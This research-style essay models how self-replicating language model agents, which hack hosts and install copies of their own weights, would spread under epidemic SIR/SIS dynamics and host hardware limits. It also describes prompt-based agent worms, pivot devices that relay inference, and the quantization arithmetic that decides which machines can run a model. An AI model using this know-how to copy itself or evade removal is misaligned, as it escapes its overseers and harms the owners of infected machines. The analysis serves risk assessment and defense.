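# How Host Hardware Limits Would Shape the Spread of Self-Replicating Language Model Agents

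## Worms, language model agents and the vocabulary of epidemics

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Worms first drew wide notice in 1988, and for most of their history they were small, rigid programs that ran on almost any machine with the right security flaw. In 2026, two research groups built worms driven by large language models. On machines the researchers controlled, these agents broke into other computers and installed working copies of their models, and some of the copies did the same.

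A self-replicating language model agent needs much more from a computer than a classic worm does. It needs a security flaw to get in, then enough memory and processing power to run its model, or a link to another machine that has them. Many computers have the flaw but lack the hardware. Long before computers existed, epidemiologists worked out most of the mathematics needed to estimate how far this shortage would slow, shrink or stop an outbreak in a population of machines.

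### From worm to weight-carrying agent

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (2003), Weaver, Paxson and colleagues distinguished worms from viruses by whether they need a person's help to spread. A virus attaches itself to files that would otherwise stay put, so it can't spread until somebody does something such as opening the file. A worm needs no such help, though they admitted that the line is blurry. They also split a worm's spread into the steps of finding a new machine, getting its code across and starting to run there. The last step strongly affects how fast a worm spreads. A worm that waits for a user to log in may sit idle for days, while one that attacks an always-on service starts as soon as it arrives.

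A host's hardware hardly affects how a conventional worm spreads. Slammer, a worm of 2003, fitted into a single network packet, and a program that small will run on any machine that has the vulnerable software. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) assumed that every infected machine compromises new ones at the same rate, whatever its processor speed, connection or location. They knew this was an approximation. It was a decent one for Code Red, the web-server worm they were modeling, but it is the first of the model's assumptions to fail for a language model agent.

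A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it requires a machine with enough fast memory to hold the weights. An agent is a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model information and carries out the commands it writes. A weight-carrying agent replicates by installing its own model on a new machine. In the tests that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a full copy consisted of the weights, the inference software, the harness and the prompt. A run counted as a success only once the new model answered requests. The smallest model that succeeded ran on one A100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest ran on two H100s, newer processors with 80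 gigabytes each.

An agent's larger size makes it more flexible than a classic worm. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe the difference as one between encoded and generated attack logic. A classic worm carries a finite list of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws stops it. Because an agent works out an approach to each machine it meets, patching one flaw blocks only the attacks that use it. An agent can therefore get into more machines than a classic worm can, but its size means it can run on fewer.

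Some security experts think language models are too large to spread the way worms do. One of them, Watkins, told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that something as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could not feasibly replicate itself. That may well be right about Mythos, but the objection is weaker for the models in the two experiments, which fitted on one or two processors. For those models, its strength depends on how many machines have such processors and how long the copying takes.

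### Three things people call AI worms

Press coverage tends to use "AI worm" for anything that spreads and involves a language model. Mousicos (2026) defines the term in *AI Worms* as self-replicating programs that spread autonomously, and credits a report Anthropic had just released with identifying the threat first. But both of the experiments above came out months earlier, and a demonstration with self-copying prompts dates from 2024. Grouping different kinds of "AI worm" under one term matters more than the order of discovery, because hardware limits them in quite different ways.

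Weight-carrying agents bring their own model, so no company can cut them off by closing an account. But every self-sufficient copy needs a machine that can run the model.

Other malware sends requests to a model on somebody else's computer. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes PromptSteal, which Russian military hackers used against Ukrainian targets. According to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*, PromptSteal queries an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on the hosting site Hugging Face, and the model writes one-line Windows commands for it to run. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some malware calls Google's Gemini in a similar way. PromptSteal steals data and is not a worm, but a worm could use the same arrangement. It would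 run on nearly anything with an internet connection, but it would depend on a provider who can watch its requests and refuse them. QuietVault, also described by Help Net Security, is an in-between case because it uses AI tools that the victim has already installed.

Self-copying prompts are pieces of text that lead an AI agent to pass the same text on to other agents, without copying the model itself. The 2024 demonstration, Morris II, spread among email assistants. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did something similar on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for long-running agents, without any access to model weights. Air and colleagues class this as a different threat model from models copying themselves, which seems right because each agent's owner already supplies the inference. A prompt can therefore spread through a million agents without any new graphics processors.

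The epidemic mathematics fits all of them, though, and self-copying prompts are the simplest case. If each meeting between two agents passes the text on with probability *p*, the text tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/*p* others, according to a rule of thumb in *Mind Viruses* (2026). If *p* is one in five, an agent has to meet more than five others to infect more than one of them on average.

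### The SI, SIR and SIS models

Epidemiologists sort a population into compartments and model how fast individuals move between them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) reviews the standard models, which can describe vulnerable machines instead of people. Let $s$ be the fraction of vulnerable machines that are susceptible to infection, $i$ the fraction that are infected, and $r$ the fraction removed because somebody has patched them, isolated them or switched them off.

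The models depend on two rates. The infection rate, $\beta$, is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per day while all the others are still susceptible. The removal rate, $\mu$, is the rate at which defenders clean, isolate or switch off infected machines, so an infection lasts $1/\mu$ days on average.

The susceptible-infected (SI) model has no removal:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\, s, \qquad s = 1 - i$$

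The product $i\,s$ appears because an infection takes an infected machine and a susceptible one. Once half the machines carry the worm, half of all attempts hit a machine that already has it. Staniford and colleagues fitted this equation to Code Red, writing $K$ for the infection rate. Its solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

$$i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta (t-T)}}{1 + e^{\beta (t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the moment at which half the machines are infected. Growth starts out exponential, slows as targets run short, and ends with every vulnerable machine infected. The model suits outbreaks that outrun any cleanup.

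The susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model adds defenders whose work lasts:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta\, i\, s, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\, s - \mu\, i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \mu\, i$$

An SIR outbreak always ends, usually with some machines that never caught anything.

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, cleaning a machine does not protect it, and the machine goes straight back into the susceptible pool:

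$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\, s - \mu\, i, \qquad s = 1 - i$$

Setting the left side to zero gives a steady level of infection, $i = 1 - \mu/\beta$, which can persist indefinitely if $\beta$ is larger than $\mu$. Agent infections could plausibly persist in this way. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies of their worm can re-infect machines that defenders have cleaned, and an agent that generates its own attacks may find a second way in after defenders close the first.

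At the very start of an outbreak nearly every machine is susceptible, so $s$ is close to 1, and the SIR and SIS equations both shrink to

$$\frac{di}{dt} \approx (\beta - \mu)\, i, \qquad i(t) \approx i(0)\, e^{(\beta-\mu)t}$$

The infection grows if $\beta$ exceeds $\mu$. Put as a ratio, it grows if

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\mu} > 1$$

The reproduction number, $R_0$, is the number of machines one infected machine infects per day multiplied by the number of days it stays infected. For agents, the unrestricted reproduction number is the number of machines one infected machine would infect in a fully susceptible population if every machine had inference available. Early in the spread, when nearly all machines are still susceptible, the doubling time is $\ln 2/(\beta-\mu)$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which each infected machine infects others and $\mu$ is the rate at which infected machines are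 removed. Each machine infected with Code Red infected about 1.8 others per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes if removal is ignored.

How fast an infection spreads depends on both $R_0$ and the generation time, which is the interval between a machine's infection and the infections it causes. If $R_0$ is 2 and every infection takes exactly one generation, new infections double each generation, whether a generation lasts a minute or a week. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested attacks that pass between agents and found a median generation time of 10 time steps for every model, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. For an agent that carries its own weights, the time needed to move and start the model could set the generation time. The SEIR model represents such a delay by adding a compartment for "exposed" individuals, who have caught an infection but cannot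 yet pass it on. A machine still waiting for the weights to arrive would be in this compartment.

### A small outbreak by hand

In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 1,000 vulnerable machines are infected. The infection rate is 1 per day and the removal rate is one half per day, so $R_0$ is 2. Removed machines are assumed to stay removed.

On day 0, each of the 10 infected machines would infect one other if all the others were susceptible. Because 99% of the population is susceptible, they infect 9.9 machines in total. Defenders remove half of the original 10 that day, so day 1 starts with 10 + 9.9 − 5 = 14.9 infected machines. Repeating this calculation gives the rounded figures in the table below.

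| Day | Susceptible | Infected | Removed | New infections that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 980 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 965 | 22 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 914 | 47 | 40 | 43 |
| 6 | 814 | 90 | 96 | 74 |
| 8 | 652 | 147 | 201 | 96 |
| 10 | 462 | 179 | 359 | 83 |
| 12 | 314 | 151 | 535 | 47 |
| 15 | 211 | 69 | 720 | 15 |
| 20 | 173 | 11 | 816 | 2 |

In this toy example, the number of infected machines peaks on day 10, just after the number of susceptible machines drops below 500. With $R_0$ at 2, an infected machine replaces itself only while at least half of its attempts find a susceptible target. After the peak, infections decline, leaving about 170 machines untouched. (The continuous equations leave about 200; the difference comes from the table's coarse daily steps.) The formula for the doubling time gives 1.4 days, but infections in the table take a little under two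 days to double, because a newly infected machine cannot infect others until the next day.

If the infection rate falls to 0.4 and nothing else changes, $R_0$ is 0.8. The 10 machines infect about 4 others on the first day, while defenders remove 5. The outbreak dies out after fewer than 40 further infections, even in a population of a million.

Two simplifications make the calculation look more reliable than it is. It uses averages, but real outbreaks start with a few machines and depend heavily on chance. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress that an $R_0$ above 1 makes an outbreak possible without guaranteeing it. At the rates in the table, an outbreak that began from a single machine would have an even chance of dying out by itself. The equations also assume that every machine can reach every other equally easily, which no firewalled network allows.

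### Compute hosts and pivot-only devices

The equations also treat all infected machines as interchangeable, which is their most serious simplification for weight-carrying agents. A compute host is a vulnerable machine with enough memory and speed to run the agent's model. A pivot-only device is a vulnerable machine that cannot run the model but can relay the agent's connections and commands. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used both, and its agents on machines without a graphics processor forwarded their reasoning to agents on machines that had one.

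The compute share, $g$, is the fraction of vulnerable machines that are compute hosts. It depends on the model as much as on the machines. A good desktop computer is a pivot-only device for an agent whose model needs 80 gigabytes, but may be a compute host for an agent with a smaller model.

Nobody appears to have published an epidemic model of language model agents built on this division. The closest work is *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts the SIR compartments to sessions of AI agents that pick up unsafe behavior from one another. It lists finite capacity among the factors that can shift the threshold. But its infections change what an agent has read and do not move the weights, so the paper does not address whether the next machine could run a language model.

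For weight-carrying agents, the three quantities to find are an outbreak's threshold, speed and reach. The threshold is the point at which the outbreak can grow. With the hardware limit applied, the compute-limited reproduction number, $R_c$, replaces $R_0$, and growth requires $R_c$ above 1. An agent that could get into five machines for each one it holds still fails to spread if, on average, fewer than one of the five can run it. Speed is the doubling time in the early phase. Reach is the share of vulnerable machines that the outbreak eventually infects. It helps to count compute hosts and pivot-only devices separately, since a few compute hosts might direct many pivot-only devices.

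In the SIR model, the share of machines that an outbreak eventually infects depends almost entirely on $R_0$ if the outbreak starts small. Halving both the infection rate and the removal rate makes the outbreak take twice as long, but the same number of machines escape infection. A slow agent would infect fewer machines in the end only because defenders would not remove infections more slowly to match.

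## What past worm outbreaks measured

The epidemic equations need values for the infection rate, the removal rate and the size of the vulnerable population. Experiments on closed networks can't give realistic values for the last two, because both depend on how millions of owners maintain their computers. Six outbreaks of conventional worms between 2001 and 2017 provide some evidence on both, and also show how quickly a worm can spread when hardware hardly limits it.

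### Counting infected machines from outside

Nobody can inspect every computer on the internet, so researchers estimate the size of an outbreak from the traffic that infected machines send. A network telescope monitors a large block of internet addresses, almost none of which are assigned to computers. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, but a worm that picks addresses at random will hit them constantly. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes a telescope at the University of California, San Diego, that covers about 1/256 of all addresses in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system at the time. If a worm is equally likely to pick any address, the telescope receives about one in every 256 packets it sends.

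*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, tracked the Code Red outbreak of July 2001 using a block of that size and two smaller ones. An infected machine sent about 11 probes a second, so it would reach the large block within half a minute on average. The paper counted an address as infected once it had probed at least two nonexistent machines. It found more than 359,000 such addresses in under 14 hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), recorded 74,856 addresses infected with Slammer, which attacked database servers, in half an hour. That is a lower bound, because a bug in Slammer's random number generator kept many infected machines from ever probing the monitored addresses.

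Sinkholes can measure worms that contact a server for instructions. Machines infected with Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, tried every day to reach a changing list of web domains for instructions. Defenders took over those domains and logged the machines that connected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analyzed nearly six years of these logs. The internet measurement group CAIDA recorded the worm's first day with a network telescope, which detected 114,911 machines scanning in a single hour on 21 November 2008. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of infected machines at well over 6 million in spring 2010.

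Records of Mirai, which spread among internet-connected devices in 2016, are more scattered. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) combined several kinds of measurement and found that infections peaked at 600,000. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives Mirai's early doubling time. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* uses data from 7,500 honeypots, which are decoy devices that record attempts to break into them.

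WannaCry, the data-encrypting worm of 2017, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it early, after seven hours, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report by Halstead and Righetti (2026) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They estimate the damage at about $1 billion. Neither the duration nor the damage helps much in estimating an infection rate.

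Dashes in the table mark missing figures. The recalculated doubling times come from the infection rates, by a method explained below.

| Worm | Vulnerable population | Early doubling time | Peak size | Removal | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | At least 359,000 | 37 minutes as published; 26 recalculated | At least 359,000 in 14 hours | Patched share rose from 32% to 64% after 1 August | Telescope and patch survey (Moore and colleagues) |
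| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds as published; 6 recalculated | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Filtering within an hour, too late to limit spread | Unused networks and traffic monitors (Moore and colleagues) |
| Witty, 2004 | About 12,000 | — | At most 12,000, most within 45 minutes | Half inactive after 12 hours | Telescope (Shannon and Moore) |
| Conficker, 2008 | A third of machines unpatched in January 2009 | — | Over 6 million in spring 2010 | Median decline of 37% a year after the peak | Sinkhole (Asghari and colleagues); press report for the size (Dark Reading) |
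| Mirai, 2016 | — | 76 minutes | 600,000 | Would die out without reseeding | Combined measurements (Antonakakis and colleagues); telemetry (Cloudflare); honeypots |
| WannaCry, 2017 | — | — | — | Kill switch after seven hours | Historical account (Halstead and Righetti) |

Most of these counts are of internet addresses, which don't reliably show how many machines were infected. Many providers periodically give a customer a new address, so one infected computer can be counted several times. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Shared connections cause the opposite error, since a whole office may appear under one address. To handle changing addresses, Asghari and colleagues averaged the number seen per hour. This undercounts infected machines but makes it possible to compare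 countries.

Telescopes also miss a lot of what happens behind firewalls. The Code Red data contained 390 addresses from a range reserved for private networks, which suggests that the worm had infected more machines on internal networks without being detected. Telescopes would miss much more of an outbreak of agents. An agent that studies its surroundings before choosing a target has no reason to send packets to empty addresses, so a telescope might record very little.

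### Fitting a growth rate to Code Red

The logistic curve has two unknowns, the infection rate $\beta$ and the midpoint $T$. Rearranging it gives

$$\ln\frac{i}{1-i} = \beta\,(t-T)$$

If the model is right, the left side plotted against time is a straight line with slope $\beta$ that crosses zero at $T$. Making the plot first requires choosing a ceiling, the count reached when every vulnerable machine has the worm.

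Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of probes that reached one organization, the Chemical Abstracts Service, each hour. They preferred probes to distinct addresses because the number of probes arriving at a site rises in step with the number of infected machines, while a count of addresses lags behind because an infected machine may take a while to probe any particular site. With a ceiling of 510,000 probes an hour, they found $\beta = 1.8$ per hour and a midpoint of 16:54 UTC. Moore and colleagues compared the same curve with their count of addresses, using a ceiling of 360,000, $\beta = 1.6$ and a midpoint of 16:00. The two teams' growth rates for the same day differed by about 12%, and their midpoints by almost an hour.

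As an illustration, the table below shows the curve that the constants from the telescope fit produce.

| Time (UTC) | Infected machines on the curve | $\ln\frac{i}{1-i}$ | Growth over the previous hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 600 | −6.4 | |
| 13:00 | 2,900 | −4.8 | ×4.9 |
| 14:00 | 14,100 | −3.2 | ×4.8 |
| 15:00 | 60,500 | −1.6 | ×4.3 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 | 0 | ×3.0 |
| 17:00 | 299,500 | 1.6 | ×1.7 |
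| 18:00 | 345,900 | 3.2 | ×1.2 |

The third column rises by exactly 1.6 each hour, while hourly growth starts close to fivefold and then slows. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it gains $\beta N/4$ machines per hour, with $N$ the number of vulnerable machines. This works out to 2,400 a minute, which agrees fairly well with the measured peak of about 2,000, although a router filter cut off the best data at 16:30, near the peak.

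An infection rate $\beta$ of 1.6 per hour implies a doubling time of $\ln 2/1.6$ hours, or 26 minutes. The published figure of 37 minutes matches $1/\beta$, the average time an infected machine takes to infect one other. The infected population doubles sooner because some machines find a victim early, and those victims start spreading the worm immediately. The published doubling time for Slammer has the same discrepancy. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine infected 7 others per minute and called this equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds, but the logistic model gives about 6 seconds. The difference matters little in a historical account, but anyone who uses either published doubling time to calculate an infection rate will get a result about 30% too low.

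For a worm that probes addresses at random, the infection rate also contains information about the vulnerable population:

$$\beta = \frac{vN}{2^{32}}$$

Here $v$ is the number of probes an infected machine sends per unit of time, and $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, is the number of IPv4 addresses. Slammer averaged about 4,000 probes a second per machine in its early phase. At that speed, an infection rate of 7 per minute requires roughly 125,000 vulnerable machines, which is plausible given the lower bound of 75,000.

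Staniford and colleagues used this proportionality when Code Red came back on 1 August. The program had not changed, but the best fit was now only $\beta = 0.7$, from which they inferred that fewer than 40% of the vulnerable systems remained. But Moore and colleagues, who had been checking a random 10,000 of the July victims each day, found that only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. On its first day back, the worm still reached about 275,000 addresses, 77% of July's total. The growth rate probably fell for other reasons as well, since some internet providers had blocked web traffic to and from their customers. The survey is the better guide to patching, because the growth rate depends on every obstacle to infection.

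A fit to the early phase cannot show how far an outbreak is from the threshold, because early growth depends only on the difference $\beta - \mu$. A measured growth rate of 1.6 per hour could come from an infection rate of 1.6 with no removal, or from an infection rate of 3.2 with a removal rate of 1.6. In the second case $R_0$ is 2, and halving the infection rate would bring the outbreak to the threshold. Telling the two cases apart requires separate data on removal. Asghari and colleagues had a related problem with Conficker, because quite different parameter values in the SIR model fitted the data for some countries equally well. They instead used a logistic curve up to the peak and an exponential decline after it, without claiming that either described the underlying mechanism.

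### Congestion and countermeasures

The number of Code Red probes fell over the last several hours of 19 July, before the worm's built-in midnight shutdown. A logistic curve cannot reproduce this decline, because it can level off but never fall. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) attributes the decline to people patching, cleaning and disconnecting machines during the outbreak, and to the worm's own traffic overloading routers, which slowed its search for new victims.

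Their two-factor model needs one more compartment than SIR, for machines that owners protect before the worm arrives. With $q$ for the fraction of machines in that compartment, and the other symbols as before, the model is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta(t)\,s\,i - \frac{dq}{dt}, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta(t)\,s\,i - \mu\,i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \mu\,i$$

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \nu\,s\,(i+r), \qquad \beta(t) = \beta_0\,(1-i)^{\eta}$$

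The term $i+r$ is the share of machines that have ever been infected. The model uses it as a proxy for publicity, so as it grows, the owners of other machines patch faster, at a pace set by $\nu$. The exponent $\eta$ sets how strongly congestion slows the worm, and at $\eta = 0$ the infection rate stays constant.

Zou and colleagues matched the Code Red data with $\beta_0 = 0.8$, $\mu = 0.05$, $\nu = 0.06$ and $\eta = 3$, in the model's own time units. With those values, the infection rate drops to about half its starting level when 20% of machines carry the worm, and to an eighth when 50% do. The starting reproduction number, $R_0$, is $0.8/0.05 = 16$. In a plain SIR model with that $R_0$, infections would keep rising until only 6% of machines remained susceptible, whereas in the two-factor model they start to fall with 29% still susceptible if 40% are infected at that point.

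Staniford and colleagues thought Code Red had found the bulk of its victims by about 19:00 UTC, but Zou and colleagues calculate that it had infected only about 60% of the susceptible servers online at that time. If Zou and colleagues are right, as many as 600,000 machines could have been vulnerable, and the number infected is a poor measure of the number at risk.

The model fits better than the logistic curve, but its makers chose its several adjustable constants to match the data. The evidence on removal is also weak. Zou and colleagues read the telescope data as showing more than 150,000 machines deactivated before midnight, but Moore and colleagues, who collected those data, wrote that most infected machines stopped only in the last hour. Some of those machines may have had fast clocks, so the worm's own timer switched them off early.

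Slammer gives clearer evidence of congestion. Its early spread closely matched the logistic curve, but after about three minutes its probe rate abruptly levelled off at 55 million probes a second across the internet. If 75,000 infected machines had each kept up the early average of 4,000 a second, the total would have been 300 million. Network links ran out of capacity, so each new copy competed with existing ones for bandwidth. Weight-carrying agents could slow their own spread in a similar way if many infected machines had to wait for inference from the same few compute hosts. A natural way to model this would be an infection rate that falls as infections rise.

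Chance had little effect on the simulated spread of Code Red. Zou and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times with a million machines and 10 initial infections, and the runs never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. An outbreak that depended on a few hundred compute hosts would be much less predictable.

### Saturating a small population

Before Slammer, security experts did not consider software with fewer than about 20,000 installations on the internet a likely target for scanning worms, because a random probe would rarely find a vulnerable machine. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) warned that small numbers no longer protected such software, reasoning that a worm that could infect 75,000 machines in 10 minutes could infect 20,000 in under an hour.

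The Witty worm proved them right the following year. It attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems, and only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. Their owners cared enough about security to run a firewall, and a patch was already available. But the worm came out one day after the flaw became public and infected most of those machines within about 45 minutes.

Witty had 12,000 vulnerable machines to infect among 4.3 billion addresses, so one random packet in about 358,000 would reach a target. At the peak of the outbreak, the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second, enough to reach a target roughly every six minutes. Witty also infected 110 machines in the first 10 seconds, which Shannon and Moore attribute to a prepared list of targets or to computers the attacker already controlled. Putting 110 starting machines and the peak packet rate into the logistic curve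 gives 93% infected after 45 minutes. (This is an illustration, and it favors faster spread by assuming the peak rate throughout.) At Code Red's 11 probes a second, infections among the same 12,000 machines would have taken more than six hours to double.

So if compute hosts are rare, that alone won't keep an agent from reaching most of them. But Witty spread through a sparse population because it was fast, and an agent that has to work out how to enter each machine can't send hundreds of attacks a second. It would have to compensate by choosing its targets well, which depends on how networks are laid out.

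### How long infected machines stay infected

Removal varied far more between outbreaks than the equations' single constant $\mu$ might suggest. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a port that little critical traffic needed. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could.

Owners responded slowly to Code Red even though it was front-page news. In the last week of July, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. The share doubled only once the worm was spreading again. By 14 August, owners in the United Kingdom had patched 66% of the machines Moore and colleagues surveyed there, compared with 13% in China. Many of the infected machines seem to have been office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Infections rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell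 in the evening as people switched off their computers and went home.

Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, and then declined at a median rate of 0.9% a week, which halves the total in about 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Peak infection ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others. Part of the difference came from how many people still used Windows XP or Vista.

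Half of the machines infected with the Witty worm had stopped transmitting within 12 hours. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the worm overwriting random parts of the hard disk until the computer crashed.

This range could determine whether an agent spreads or dies out. Suppose an agent infects one new machine a week while targets are plentiful. If machines drop out as slowly as they did with Conficker, $R_0$ is about 110. If they drop out as fast as with Witty, it is about 0.1 and the agent dies out. Neither extreme is a good forecast. Defenders had already cut Conficker off from its operators, so internet providers had little reason to rush the cleanup, and its weekly decline is net of any new infections. Witty crashed its hosts, which an agent trying to keep them would avoid. Still, a thousandfold range in removal rates makes any estimate of the threshold very uncertain.

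Mirai shows that an infection can persist even when its reproduction number $R$ is below 1. According to *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept infecting new devices directly. Below that threshold, each directly infected device leads on average to $1/(1-R)$ infections, including its own, which is ten infections at $R = 0.9$. Mirai's early doubling time of 76 minutes may therefore partly reflect direct infection by its operators, as well as spread from infected devices.

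### Which measurements apply to agents

Patching, cleanup and exposure depend mostly on people and networks, so figures from past worms are a reasonable starting point for agents. The Slammer patch had been out for six months when the worm began spreading. A third of machines still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, a few months after its release. Automatic updates have improved since then, so ordinary computers may now be patched sooner.

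Exposure, meaning which machines accept connections from which others, will also matter regardless of what is connecting. Conficker's original version could only enter a machine that was unpatched, online, outside a firewall and accepting connections on the right ports. An agent would face similar barriers, and it would lose its compute hosts every evening if they were office workstations that people switched off.

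The scan rates and payload sizes measured for past worms don't apply to language model agents. Code Red sent 11 probes a second and Slammer sent 4,000, but both repeated one action without examining the result in any depth. Slammer fitted into 404 bytes, Code Red took about 4 kilobytes and Nimda, another worm of 2001, took about 60. A 40-gigabyte model file would be about 100 million times the size of Slammer, so the time an agent needs to copy itself has to be measured in experiments with agents.

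In the classic models, one fixed exploit determines which machines are vulnerable. $N$ is the number of machines running a particular piece of software without its patch, and it can only shrink as people patch. An agent also isn't limited to one exploit, so its $N$ depends on which weaknesses the model can find and use. $N$ could grow during an outbreak if the agent found a new weakness, or over the years as models improve.

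### Does a worm need a powerful exploit?

Halstead and Righetti regard access to what they call elite exploits as the main bottleneck for worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. These exploits work on widely used software, need no user action and let an attacker run code remotely with high privileges. If they are scarce, large worms will be scarce too, even if many people want to release one.

Their most persuasive evidence is from 2017. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits of this kind, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, a worm that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The longer history supports the same conclusion. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, but as software became harder to break into, major attacks increasingly came from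 states.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Most agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other steps in making such a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read an earlier version of the report before answering, so their agreement is not very independent of it. In the scenario they considered, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the report's risk model, the added damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

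The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. If models can write elite exploits, the bottleneck eases for everyone, including any agent that carries such a model.

An agent that works out its own attacks, as Guan and colleagues' did, may not need an elite exploit if it can use many ordinary weaknesses, such as bad passwords, careless settings and old unpatched flaws. Nimda had at least five ways of spreading, including email, open network folders and back doors left by earlier worms. A later version of Conficker could also spread through weak passwords and USB devices. But both worms exploited a serious flaw in Microsoft software too, so they show only that ordinary weaknesses help a worm spread. Mirai is better evidence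 that they can be enough, because Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques had been sufficient to take over huge numbers of low-end devices.

The number of computers exposed by a set of ordinary weaknesses depends on how much those weaknesses overlap. If ten weaknesses each affect 2% of computers and are independent, 18% of computers have at least one, enough for a sizable outbreak, but the total stays at 2% if they all affect the same neglected computers. The Conficker data suggest considerable clustering. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker sinkhole logs with those of GameoverZeus, a later botnet, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs, although each infection affected only a small fraction of broadband users. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but comparing the logs day by day still gives 6%,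 far more than chance would produce.

The bottleneck argument therefore seems right for an outbreak as sudden and wide as WannaCry, which needs one method that works at once on a large share of the world's computers. It is weaker for an agent that spreads slowly through badly maintained networks, if removal is also slow. Some of the machines with those ordinary weaknesses would still have to be able to run the agent's model. Mirai's 600,000 infections are the best evidence that simple methods can infect many machines, but they were on low-end devices, almost none of which could have served as a compute host.

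## How many machines can run a capable model

The memory and speed a compute host needs depend mainly on the size of the agent's model, so simple arithmetic shows roughly which machines qualify. Counting those machines is much harder because no hardware survey counts vulnerable computers separately. Plausible estimates of the compute share range from about 0.001% to more than 75%, depending on the model and the population of machines.

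### Memory

A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the memory they take up is roughly

$$\text{bytes} \approx \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits, which usually makes the model slightly less capable. At 16 bits, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes (GB) and a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB. At exactly 4 bits, they would take up 4.5 GB and 13.5 GB, but common 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which bring the average closer to 5 bits and the files to about 5.5 GB and 16 GB.

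Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that Air and colleagues got to copy itself, has 122 billion parameters. Its weights took up about 119 GB, or just under 8 bits per parameter. That is too much for one 80 GB processor but fits comfortably on two. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 61 GB, still about twice what the largest gaming cards hold.

The machine also needs memory for the text the agent is working on. A model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. For example, a model with 48 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each, needs about 0.2 megabytes per token, or 6 GB for 30,000 tokens. With that much added, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits no longer fits on a 16 GB graphics card, but it fits on a 24 GB one with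 some room left. Newer designs store less, and an agent can work with a shorter text, but Air and colleagues found that running out of room for text was already one of the two usual reasons why copying failed once it had begun.

### Speed

To write one token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for it. For a single agent, this reading generally takes longer than the calculations, so

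$$\text{tokens per second} \lesssim \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of weights read per token}}$$

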